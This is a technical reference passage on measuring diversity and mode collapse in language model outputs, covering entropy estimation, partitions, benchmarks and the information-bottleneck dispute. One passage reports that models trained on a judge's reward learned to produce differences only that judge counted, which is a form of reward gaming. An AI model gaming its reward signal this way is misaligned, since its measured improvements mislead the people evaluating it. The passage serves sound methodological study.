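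Persistence landscapes, which come from the mathematical study of the shape of data, record how clusters merge. The method links all texts within a distance r of each other and slowly increases r. Each text begins as its own cluster, and clusters disappear as they join others. Each cluster becomes a triangle in the landscape, whose base runs from the distance where the cluster appears to the distance where it merges. Clusters that last over a wider range of distances get taller triangles, so broad groups that stay apart stand out without anyone having to choose a distance threshold.

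Reducing the landscape to one number again requires a choice, here between the total area of its triangles and the sum of their heights. A triangle's area grows with the square of its base, so moving two texts twice as far apart quadruples the total area but only doubles the sum of the heights. Using the area therefore gives much more weight to a few distant outliers.

In their standard forms, both methods ignore how often each text occurs, which is a more basic limitation for measuring mode collapse. A model that gives one answer 99 times and another once has the same magnitude and the same landscape as a model that gives the same two answers 50 times each, although their plug-in entropies are 0.06 and 0.69 nats. Anyone who uses these curves to study collapse needs to report the answer frequencies as well as the embedding, the distance and the range of scales.

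## Comparing models for diversity and mode collapse

To show mode collapse, researchers compare two sets of outputs, from two models or two training stages of one model. The comparison is fair only if they use the same partition, sample size and estimator for both sets. Even then, one set can be more diverse than the other at one resolution and less diverse at another.

### A ranking that reverses

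Suppose model A gives four ideas equally often and always words each idea the same way. Model B gives two ideas, also equally often, but has eight equally likely wordings for each. The table shows the true values and the average results from ten answers per model. All entropies are in nats.

| Partition | Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By idea | True entropy | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| By idea | Average plug-in entropy, ten answers | 1.22 | 0.64 |
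| By idea | Average number of classes, ten answers | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| By wording | True entropy | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| By wording | Average plug-in entropy, ten answers | 1.22 | 1.95 |
| By wording | Average number of classes, ten answers | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Model A has higher entropy when outputs are grouped by idea, and model B has higher entropy when they are grouped by wording. By the chain rule, the entropy by wording is the entropy of ideas plus the average entropy of wordings within an idea, which is 1.39 + 0 for A and 0.69 + 2.08 for B. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative than reporting a total, because it shows how much of each model's diversity comes from ideas and how much from wording.

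A partition coarser than exact wording can also reverse the ranking. If an equivalence test splits each of B's ideas into two equal groups, the models tie at 1.39 nats. With three equal groups per idea, B has the higher entropy, 1.79 nats to 1.39. An entailment test that separates short answers from long ones could easily split ideas this way.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found a similar conflict in models trained to solve mathematics problems. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. They had GPT-5.2 sort sets of 16 correct solutions by approach. Its judgements matched human labels on 85% of 80 test pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

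A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters used 2.30 approaches per set before training and 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded varied text, the model maintained its measured textual diversity, but the number of approaches fell to 1.52. Between steps 25 and 100 of that training, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

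### What a stable or unstable ranking supports

If one model has higher entropy at every resolution tested, the researcher can say that it is more diverse at those resolutions, for those prompts and settings. The ranking could still reverse at coarser or finer resolutions. It could also reverse between two of the tested resolutions, because one model's entropy can rise in the first steps of refining the partition and the other's in later steps.

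If model A ranks as more diverse with coarse clusters and model B does with fine ones, neither is more diverse overall. The researcher can say that A produces more distinct ideas and B more distinct wordings. Researchers who defined "different" in advance can still compare the models at the resolution that fits their definition, but they should report that the ranking changes at other resolutions. Choosing the resolution after seeing the results would let a researcher decide which model ranks higher.

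*When Models Disagree* (2026) contains both outcomes. Four models labeled public comments in two stages, and the labels were clustered at three distance thresholds. The paper reports how many of each model's 40 second-stage labels fell in that model's own first-stage clusters (kept) and how many fell in no model's first-stage clusters (new). Llama had the most new labels at every threshold (55%, 50% and 42.5%, from strictest to loosest). Gemini kept more labels than GPT at the two stricter thresholds (75% against 60%, then 77.5% against 67.5%) but fewer at the loosest (77.5% against 82.5%). That last gap is only two labels, so it could be due to chance rather than resolution.

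### The procedure

The same seven steps work for two models or for two checkpoints of one model.

1. Write down what counts as a different answer before looking at any results. Include rules for refusals, invalid replies and replies that list several answers. This prevents the researcher from choosing the definition that gives a preferred ranking.

2. Apply one partition to both models. Either pool all the answers and cluster them together in random order, or use one fixed equivalence test throughout. This avoids the trap of separate bin widths, which can hide a real difference in spread. The random order matters because greedy clustering lets early answers define the classes.

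3. Take the same number of answers per prompt from each model, with the same sampling settings. Unequal samples can make identical models look different. For model B's 16 wordings, the plug-in entropy averages 1.95 nats with ten answers and about 2.6 with 50.

4. Correct both entropies for sampling bias with the same estimator. Uncorrected figures usually make a narrow model and a broad one look too similar. In the table above, the bias cuts B's lead by wording from 1.39 nats to 0.73. If nearly every answer is a singleton, the researcher needs more answers or a coarser partition.

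5. Repeat the calculation over a range of resolutions. This catches rankings that depend on one threshold or bin width.

6. Bootstrap the difference between the models, which means recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. This catches differences that depend on a few unusual prompts.

7. Split one model's answers randomly into two equal halves and compare them as if they came from two models. Over many splits, the difference should average zero, and its spread shows how large a gap can arise by chance. This null test catches an inconsistent judge or a procedure that treats the first set differently from the second.

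Each half in the null test should be as large as each sample in the real comparison, so the model being split needs twice as many answers. The test cannot detect a fault that affects both halves equally, such as a bad threshold or too small a sample.

It is best to bootstrap by resampling prompts. The researcher calculates the difference in entropy between the models for each prompt, draws many sets of prompts at random with replacement, and averages the differences in each set. If the middle 95% of these averages excludes zero, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap. Resampling the answers to one prompt is less safe because it repeats some answers and drops others, which adds sampling bias a second time. For example, a resample of ten different answers contains only 6.5 different ones on average, and its plug-in entropy averages 1.77 nats instead of 2.30.

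Some studies can't collect samples of equal size. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of the diversity of simulated opinions, corrects for this with rarefaction, which usually means drawing random subsets of equal size from each sample. It also calibrates its measure of the difference between two conditions on a pair with nearly identical diversity.

### Two choices that can decide the result

How a study handles replies that list several answers can matter more than any threshold. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. Counting every comparison gave an effective number of 6.2, but this fell to 1.9 when the 132 replies that listed several metaphors were excluded.

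Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the 0.8 similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence in *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues used a harder test, comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence. However, clustering at this threshold would merge many different ideas.

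The number of clusters was also unstable, with three clustering methods finding 42, 5 and 4 clusters in 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original models. Jiang and colleagues' plot showed two regions, but the labels showed one dominant comparison, as 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

The choice of judge matters too, especially if training used that judge's verdicts as a reward. Lee and colleagues trained three versions of a model with a reward for approaches that a Qwen judge classified as different. By that judge's count, the three versions used 1.66 to 1.79 approaches per set, about the same as a model trained without the reward (1.70). By an independent GPT judge's count, they used 1.43 to 1.50, compared with 1.79 without the reward. The models had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted. Comparing training methods therefore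 requires a judge that was not used in training.

### NoveltyBench and functional equivalence

Zhang and colleagues call two answers functionally equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. They report its accuracy on the other 100 pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Their greedy procedure for grouping answers into classes represents each class by a random member instead of its first answer. Their main diversity score is the number of classes among ten answers, averaged over prompts.

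The 20 models tested, mostly from 2024, scored between 1.76 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 6.74 (Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters). Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Gemma 2 scored 5.66 with 2 billion parameters, 3.25 with 9 billion and 3.03 with 27 billion.

Classifier errors make small differences between scores unreliable. If the classifier had a 20% chance of separating each equivalent pair, independently of the others, a model whose ten answers were all equivalent would score about 2.0 instead of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.76 suggests that the actual error rate was lower for its answers, but false splits could still account for part of its score. The gap between GPT-4o (2.88) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.81) is too small to interpret. The gap between 1.76 and 6.74 is much too large to dismiss as classifier error.

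Scores from the same classifier may still not be comparable. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used the same classifier but compared each new answer with all the earlier answers. This gives each new answer more chances to match, which tends to produce fewer classes. They also sampled 15 answers instead of ten and divided the number of classes by the number of answers. If a model is equally likely to give either of two distinct answers, this ratio is about 20% with ten samples but 13% with 15.

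Comparisons within Xu and Zhang's study are sounder. They had four models reason in English or one of 14 other languages before answering in English, and scored the answers by classes and by average embedding similarity. On the same benchmark's prompts, the two measures agreed in 53 of 56 comparisons on whether another language gave more or less diverse answers than English, and all three exceptions came from one model.

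### Different tasks need different definitions

A single definition of "different" doesn't suit every request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight categories, each with its own definition. The table gives one example from each of five categories.

| Request | What counts as a different answer |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing: one answer is correct |
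| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | Another solution strategy |
| Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as tone or theme |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view or perspective |

To test these definitions, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Half saw the definition for each task, and the other half judged only whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so the definitions largely match what people already mean by "different".

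Automatic measures varied much more in how well they matched the group that saw no definitions. Correlations with that group were 0.90 to 0.94 for language model judges given the task definitions, 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary differences and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. On questions with several correct answers, the classifier's correlation was only 0.13. The figures for single categories are rough because each category contained just 15 pairs. The study left out mathematics because the annotators lacked the background.

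A researcher can therefore partition outputs differently for riddles and for mathematics, as long as both models get the same partition on each task. The results should be reported separately for each task, because an average over tasks can hide one where the models' ranking reverses.

### Exact matches in the One-Word Census

Parikh avoids judges and embeddings by asking models for a single word. The first version of the census, in July 2026, covered 44 models. The October version covers 105 models and uses 96 prompts. One prompt is "pick a word", and the others name a category, as in "Name a tree". Two answers belong to the same class if they match after a program converts them to lowercase, removes punctuation, and merges plurals and spelling variants. Adding a table of spelling variants hardly changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.999), so the remaining choices about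 spelling matter little.

The wording of the prompt matters much more. The models answered "diamond" 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone, while an earlier panel of 44 models gave that answer 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". Comparisons between models, or between models and people, need identical prompts even if the classes are exact words.

The census's main score, surprisal, measures how rare a model's answers are among those of all the other models, not how much that model's own answers vary. For example, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, which is an unusual choice but shows no variety. Self-distinctness (the number of different answers divided by the number of runs) and entropy measure variety within a model, so they are the relevant measures for detecting mode collapse in one model. Surprisal and self-distinctness have a rank correlation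 of 0.70, partly because a model that samples more widely reaches rare answers more often.

The ranking also depends on the reply format. Parikh repeated the prompts without the one-word limit and took the first answer in each reply. The most common answers mostly stayed the same, with "oak" at 94% under the limit and 95% without it. But the models' surprisal scores in the two formats had a rank correlation of only 0.58.

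Equal settings are hard to guarantee across models. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all random variation, the services behind 47 of the 105 models returned answers as varied as before. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. A published comparison of commercial models therefore describes the models as companies serve them, including settings that the researcher can't control.

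In the census, Parikh tested whether the pooled answers of 41 models had changed between July and the autumn. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, was 0.021 nats per prompt between the two periods and 0.019 nats between two random halves of the same answers. The apparent change was therefore about the size of the sampling noise. For individual models, resampling the prompts gave intervals so wide that the order of neighbouring models in the ranking is unreliable.

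Parikh also measured answer entropy after each stage of post-training in three families of open models, using 20 answers per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. The table gives the published figures in nats, converted from bits.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
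|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2.21 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2.72 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.08 |

In all three families, entropy fell most at supervised fine-tuning. Twenty answers cannot give a plug-in entropy above 3.00 nats, so the base figures, especially Tülu's 2.72, are probably too low, which would make the measured fall too small. But a base model continues text instead of answering requests, so the fall is also inflated by the model learning to answer at all.

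### Where post-training loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature. They measured diversity with the length-adjusted variety of word sequences, the average distance between embeddings, a score for how much answers contradict each other, and the Vendi score.

The table shows how much of the base model's embedding diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks. The Think version learned from long reasoning traces generated by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

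| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

In the Instruct row, supervised fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, not from the base model. That stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, although the paper lists it as a 38% loss relative to the base. Measuring a stage's effect requires comparing its result with the checkpoint it started from.

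The measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. As in the comparison of models A and B, more varied wording came with less varied content. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 effective stories to about 2.6, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that this is not independent evidence, because the score uses the same embedding similarities. The finished models' stories were still logically distinct by the contradiction score.

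A fall in diversity can also mean that a model makes fewer kinds of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct answers on six tasks. About 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, but less than 10% remained on the HumanEval programming problems, where most of the lost diversity had consisted of errors.

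Keeping only correct answers makes the samples unequal in size. On one set of mathematics problems, the base model had about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, while the trained models had about 15. The Vendi score tends to rise with sample size, which puts the base model at a disadvantage. The base model still scored higher, with 1.7 effective answers against 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks, so equal samples would probably widen the gap.

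### When different measures agree

Measures tend to agree better on averages than on individual prompts. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares scores from a language model judge, embeddings and overlapping word sequences across 60 combinations of model, dataset and generation method. When novelty scores were averaged within each combination, the judge and the embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.91, and word sequences had a correlation of at least 0.72 with either, but agreement was weaker for individual outputs. For diversity, the word-sequence scores were already near their maximum when the judge rated a set of ten answers 2 or 3 out of 5, so they barely distinguished moderately diverse sets from very diverse ones.

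Two measures can also move in the same direction by very different amounts. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled embeddings, an eigenvalue-based relative of the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The instruction clearly made the texts more varied, but the evidence that it added ideas is weak.

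### Counting classes ignores their frequencies

Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both count distinct classes. An answer that appears once adds as much to this count as one that appears 90 times, so resolution affects the count differently from entropy. Splitting an occupied class in two adds one to the count but at most ln 2 times the class's share of answers to the entropy.

Suppose model C gives four ideas 25 times each in 100 answers, while model D gives one idea 94 times and three others twice each. Both have four classes, but their entropies are 1.39 and 0.29 nats. If a stricter test puts each of D's six rare answers in its own class and changes nothing else, D has seven classes and an entropy of 0.33 nats. D is still badly collapsed, but it is now more diverse than C by class count.

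*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both the number of classes and the entropy for the same partition. It tests whether an assistant's memory of earlier conversations narrows its answers, using 1,000 prompts and ten answers to each. Without memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 had more classes than GPT-5.6-Luna (3.58 versus 3.56) but lower entropy (0.95 versus 0.98 nats). Both gaps may be noise, but they show that the two measures can rank models differently even when computed from the same classes.

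Memory reduced the number of classes by 25.0% on average and the entropy by 34.1%. The larger percentage drop in entropy doesn't show that memory affected frequencies more than variety, because entropy can fall to zero while the number of classes cannot fall below 1. For example, a model that goes from two equally common answers to one loses 50% of its classes and 100% of its entropy.

Sorting each model's classes from most to least common and comparing the running totals of their shares shows whether the choice of measure matters. If one model's total is never higher than the other's at any rank, that model is at least as diverse by class count, entropy and the effective number based on squared shares. If the totals cross, the measures may disagree, and the author should report more than one.

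### What to report

A reader can check a comparison of diversity if the author states:

- the exact prompts, and what counts as a different answer, including the treatment of invalid replies and replies with several answers;
- the bins or equivalence test, with any threshold or judge prompt, and its error rates on labelled pairs from each model;
- the model versions, sampling settings and number of answers per prompt;
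- the estimator, the bias correction and the base of the logarithm;
- the number of occupied classes and singletons for each prompt;
- the result at every resolution tried, including any at which the ranking changes;
- the difference between the models with its bootstrap interval, and the difference between two halves of one model's answers;
- where to find the raw answers, so that others can group them differently.

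## Where the dependence on the partition cannot be removed

Repeating a comparison at several resolutions shows how much the result depends on the partition, but not which resolution is correct, and often none is. Sampling bias and resolution bias are errors in estimating a definite value. For a fixed partition, the plug-in estimate approaches the true discrete entropy as the sample grows. For a fixed unit of measurement, the histogram estimate approaches the differential entropy as the sample grows and the bins narrow, provided they narrow slowly enough. But neither more data nor a better estimator can determine which partition or unit to fix.

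### No limit as the bins narrow

The discrete entropy H of a smooth density is approximately h − ln w, where h is the differential entropy and w is the bin width, so H grows without limit as w shrinks. For a standard normal density, it rises from 3.72 nats at width 0.1 to 6.02 nats at width 0.01. It grows faster in more dimensions, because halving the width along each of d axes adds about d ln 2 nats.

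Watts and Crow reject the conclusion that the entropy of continuous data is infinite. They treat ½ ln N, the entropy their bin-width rule gives any N data points, as a limit on what one can learn from the data. But this value is the same for every model, so it measures only how much detail a histogram of N points can show.

The rate at which the entropy H grows as the bin width w shrinks is less arbitrary than H itself. For any smooth density on a line, H divided by −ln w approaches 1 as the bins narrow. If a share q of the answers falls on a few exact values and the rest are smoothly spread, the ratio approaches 1 − q. Alfréd Rényi introduced this limit, the information dimension, in 1959. It can reveal that a model keeps repeating certain numbers, but it can't distinguish a narrow smooth density from a broad one.

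### Differential entropy depends on the coordinates

Differential entropy stays finite for most smooth densities, but it changes with the scale of measurement. Multiplying every answer by c spreads the same probability over an interval c times as long, which divides the density by c and adds ln c to the entropy. In d dimensions, it adds d ln c. Doubling every coordinate of a 768-dimensional embedding therefore adds 532 nats, although the texts are the same.

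A change of unit adds the same amount for every model, so it cannot alter a ranking. A curved change of scale can. If g is a smooth, strictly increasing function, then

h(g(X)) = h(X) + average of ln g′(X)

and the average depends on where a model's answers lie. Suppose two models suggest a price for a product. Model A's suggestions are spread evenly between $1 and $2, and model B's between $10 and $15.

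| Scale | Model A (nats) | Model B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 0 | 1.61 |
| Logarithm of the price | −0.39 | −0.91 |

B's prices vary more in dollars, since their range is five times as wide, but A's vary more in proportion, since A's highest price is twice its lowest and B's is only 1.5 times its lowest. With narrow bins of equal width, B ranks as more varied if the researcher bins the prices, and A does if the researcher bins their logarithms. Both rankings are correct, and collecting more prices would not favour either.

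### Jaynes's reference measure

In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes traced this problem to the formula for differential entropy. Shannon's argument for entropy as a measure of information covers only discrete distributions, and the integral version does not follow from it. Jaynes derived a continuous version by starting with discrete points and packing them ever more closely.

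Suppose n points lie along a line with density m(x), so that a short interval dx contains n m(x) dx of them. If the interval has probability p(x) dx, each point in it has probability p(x)/(n m(x)). The discrete entropy is then

H ≈ ln n − ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The ln n term grows without limit, but it is the same for every distribution p. Jaynes dropped it and kept the rest:

H(relative to m) = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

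The reference measure m describes how finely the points divide each part of the line. A change of coordinates multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the entropy stay the same. But in any coordinates, B ranks as more varied if m corresponds to equal bins in dollars (constant m), and A does if it corresponds to equal bins in the logarithm of the price (m proportional to 1/x).

With this remedy, the researcher must still choose a measure, but the choice is explicit. Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions "will depend on which measure we adopt" and looked for symmetries that could determine the choice. For example, someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should treat it the same way after a change of scale. For a positive quantity x, this requirement leads to a measure proportional to 1/x. That measure would suit prices in an unknown currency, but a shop with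 a fixed budget in dollars knows the scale and may have good reason to prefer a constant measure.

It is hard to find a similar symmetry for meanings. Nobody has an agreed list of all possible story plots, or an operation on plots that plainly leaves the problem unchanged. If an encoder scales every embedding to length one, a researcher could use the uniform measure on the resulting sphere, but this choice depends on the encoder. Another encoder may spread out texts that the first placed close together, much as a logarithm spreads out low prices, in which case a measure that is uniform for one encoder is uneven for the other. Much of the sphere may also correspond to no text that anyone would write.

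### How bins shaped a theory of deep learning

A long dispute about neural networks was partly about the choice of partition. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs. They measured the mutual information between the input and each layer's activations (the numbers the layer passes on) by sorting each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

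The information rose during a short first phase of training and then fell slowly during a much longer one. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fall compression and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that the network does badly on new ones.

They had plotted the discrete entropy of the binned activations. The input completely determines the activations, so the conditional entropy of the binned activations given the input is zero, and their mutual information with the input equals their own entropy. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a network almost always gives different activations for different inputs. Without bins, the mutual information for 4,096 equally likely inputs therefore stays at ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats, throughout training.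 When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed the bins, the curves converged on that value. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues attribute the fall to the networks' use of tanh, an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. Early in training, the activations lie near zero and occupy few bins. As the weights grow, the activations spread over more bins and then concentrate in the two end bins, so the entropy of a single unit rises and then falls to about ln 2. Networks that used ReLU, which has no upper limit, showed no compression in their ReLU layers.

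Saxe and colleagues then returned to the tanh network and spaced the bins evenly in the total input to each unit, before applying tanh. Compression disappeared from most layers. The choice of scale here is like choosing whether to bin amounts in dollars or in their logarithms. Saxe and colleagues also showed that halving the weights into a linear unit and doubling the weights out of it changes the measured information if the calculation assumes a fixed amount of noise, even though the network's outputs stay the same.

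The original researchers replied that their critics had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, report that the critics tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU, while another group's estimator found it. Better estimation alone could not have settled the dispute, because the true mutual information was either constant or infinite.

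Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise inside the network so that it actually lost information, which made the question answerable. In a tanh network, the information rose, then fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. The binned entropy followed a similar course, so the original experiment had detected real clustering, although it had not measured the mutual information. The scale still mattered, since with more noise the clusters formed but the information hardly fell. A version trained to keep its activations spread out showed almost no compression, yet its accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% for the version that compressed.

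Another solution is to study networks that have their own partition. Lorenzen and colleagues used networks that round their activations to a small number of values while running, and calculated the information exactly. The output layer showed compression in every experiment. In the small networks from the original dispute, only the last hidden layer showed compression with tanh, and no hidden layer did with ReLU. So binning alone does not explain the first results, but the critics were right that compression is not universal.

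Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose measured units output only 0 or 1. In most cases the entropy ended at least 25% below its maximum, but lower entropy did not consistently go with better performance on new data. They had to leave out wide layers because sampling bias remains even when there is no partition to choose. In a test with 1,000 samples, the plug-in estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about eight binary units, and with more units it levelled off at ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

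### Exact strings as the finest partition

Text is also discrete, which suggests a natural partition in which each distinct string is a separate class. Defining this partition requires no encoder, threshold or judge. Its entropy is well defined, and finite if the average length of the outputs is finite.

String entropy can also be easier to estimate than semantic entropy. If the probability p(s) of each sampled text s is available, the average of −ln p(s) over the samples is an unbiased estimate of the string entropy. Unlike an estimate from counting distinct strings, it can exceed ln N, where N is the number of samples. Ten different stories that each have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ give an estimate of 50 nats, whereas counting them gives ln 10, or about 2.30. The probabilities must come from the sampling procedure used to generate the texts. Pimentel and colleagues note that some common procedures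 assign zero probability to texts that the underlying model allows. More than one sequence of tokens can also produce the same string, in which case p(s) is the sum of the sequences' probabilities.

Without the probabilities, a researcher has to rely on counts, and the number of possible strings has no limit. Paninski cites a 2001 theorem by Antos and Kontoyiannis for this situation. For any estimator and any rate of convergence, however slow, the error shrinks more slowly than that rate for some distribution with finite entropy.

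String entropy sets an upper limit for every other partition of the texts, because any other partition merges strings. A model with low string entropy is therefore collapsed at every resolution. High string entropy is much less informative, since by the chain rule

H(strings) = H(meanings) + H(wording given meaning)

and for long texts the second term is usually far larger. Suppose model A always tells the same story in 110 tokens, with an average of 0.5 nats of freedom in the wording of each token. Its string entropy is 55 nats. Model B chooses evenly among 100 plots and tells each in 100 tokens with the same freedom of wording. Its string entropy is 50 + ln 100, or 54.6 nats. Ten extra tokens count for more than 99 extra plots.

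Dividing by length gives B the higher entropy, at 0.546 nats per token against 0.50 for A. But if A's wording varied slightly more, its entropy would be higher again, at 0.56 nats per token, even though it would still tell only one story. String entropy is the right measure for compressing the texts, because it is the theoretical minimum for the average length of a lossless encoding. Finding out whether a model produces more than one plot still requires deciding when two plots are the same.

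### Divergences approach a limit

Measures of how much two distributions differ depend less on resolution. If two models' outputs are sorted into the same partition, refining it can raise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models but never lower it. As the partition becomes fine enough to separate all outputs, the divergence approaches that between the full distributions. Paninski uses the same property for mutual information, which is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Every binned value is a lower bound on the true value, and finer bins can bring it closer.

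The table compares two models whose answers are normally distributed, with means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Every partition has a bin edge at 0.5, so the partitions are nested. The figures assume an unlimited number of answers.

| Partition | Entropy of the first model (nats) | Divergence of the first from the second (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, below and above 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
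| Bins of width 1 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| Bins of width 0.1 | 3.72 | 0.50 |
| Limit | infinite | 0.50 |

The divergence converges as the bins narrow because both models' probabilities in each bin shrink in about the same proportion, which leaves their ratio almost unchanged. The divergence also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

The limit is infinite whenever the first model can give an answer that the second never gives, so a sampling procedure that rules out unlikely words can produce an infinite divergence between two otherwise similar models. It is also infinite if one model answers 42 most of the time and the other spreads its answers smoothly over the number line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. But two small samples of long stories rarely share a string, so if the classes are exact strings, the estimate is usually at this maximum even when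 both samples come from the same model.

For texts, the limit of ever finer partitions again reflects wording. Two models that express the same ideas in different styles can be far apart as distributions over strings. MAUVE instead compares distributions over clusters, so its result depends on the clustering resolution.

A divergence also cannot replace a measure of diversity, because it shows how much a model differs from people but not whether the model is more or less varied. Suppose people choose among eight ideas, four with a probability of 0.2 each and four with 0.05 each. Model A uses only the four common ideas, equally often, and model B uses all eight equally often. Both have a divergence of 0.22 nats from the human distribution, but the entropy is 1.39 nats for A, 1.89 for people and 2.08 for B.

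### Similarity in place of a partition

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a different approach in 2012 for measuring the diversity of species. Their formula uses a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair of types i and j, with each type's similarity to itself set at 1. The version that corresponds to Shannon entropy is

H(Z) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ)

The inner sum is the average similarity between type i and a randomly drawn answer. If different types have no similarity, this average equals pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary discrete entropy. The Vendi score uses the same kind of table but calculates an entropy from its eigenvalues.

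The ten hot drinks in the earlier example are five coffees, three green teas and two black teas. Suppose coffee has no similarity to tea, and green and black tea have a similarity of s to each other.

| Similarity of green and black tea | H(Z) (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

The two partitions from the start of this reference are now the ends of a continuous range. This removes one serious weakness of hard classes, because H(Z) barely changes if a judge splits a class into two almost identical parts. For the same reason, H(Z) stays bounded as bins narrow, provided the similarity between any two points stays fixed.

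The similarity function now sets the resolution. For a standard normal density and a Gaussian kernel, H(Z) approaches 0.60 nats as the bins narrow if the kernel's bandwidth is 1, but 2.80 nats if the bandwidth is 0.1. Once the bandwidth is small, each halving adds about ln 2 nats, just as halving a bin width does. A researcher who adopts this measure has to justify every entry in the table of similarities instead of a partition.

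### Classes defined by use

When neither the data nor the mathematics determines the classes, researchers can choose them according to their purpose. For example, Zhang and colleagues' test separates two answers if a user who has seen one would gain from seeing the other. This ties the resolution to usefulness, which readers can judge for themselves. A reader has little basis for disputing a threshold of 0.8 on embedding similarity, but can say whether a second recipe for the same soup would be useful. The test also provides a standard for checking an automatic judge.

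This seems the best justification for most studies of diversity, although it makes the entropy relative to a group of users. A tea merchant gains from seeing both green and black tea in a list of suggestions, while someone who only wants to avoid coffee may not, and neither has made a mistake. Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness or vague instructions, and clearer examples can reduce it. The rest reflects differences in what people want, which more annotators would measure more precisely but not reduce.

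Judgements of use may also fail to be transitive, in which case they do not define classes. If each of ten soup recipes has slightly more chilli than the one before, a cook might gain nothing from seeing two neighbouring versions but a lot from seeing the mildest and the hottest. The judgements can also depend on reading order, since a one-line summary adds nothing after the full recipe, but the full recipe adds a lot after the summary.

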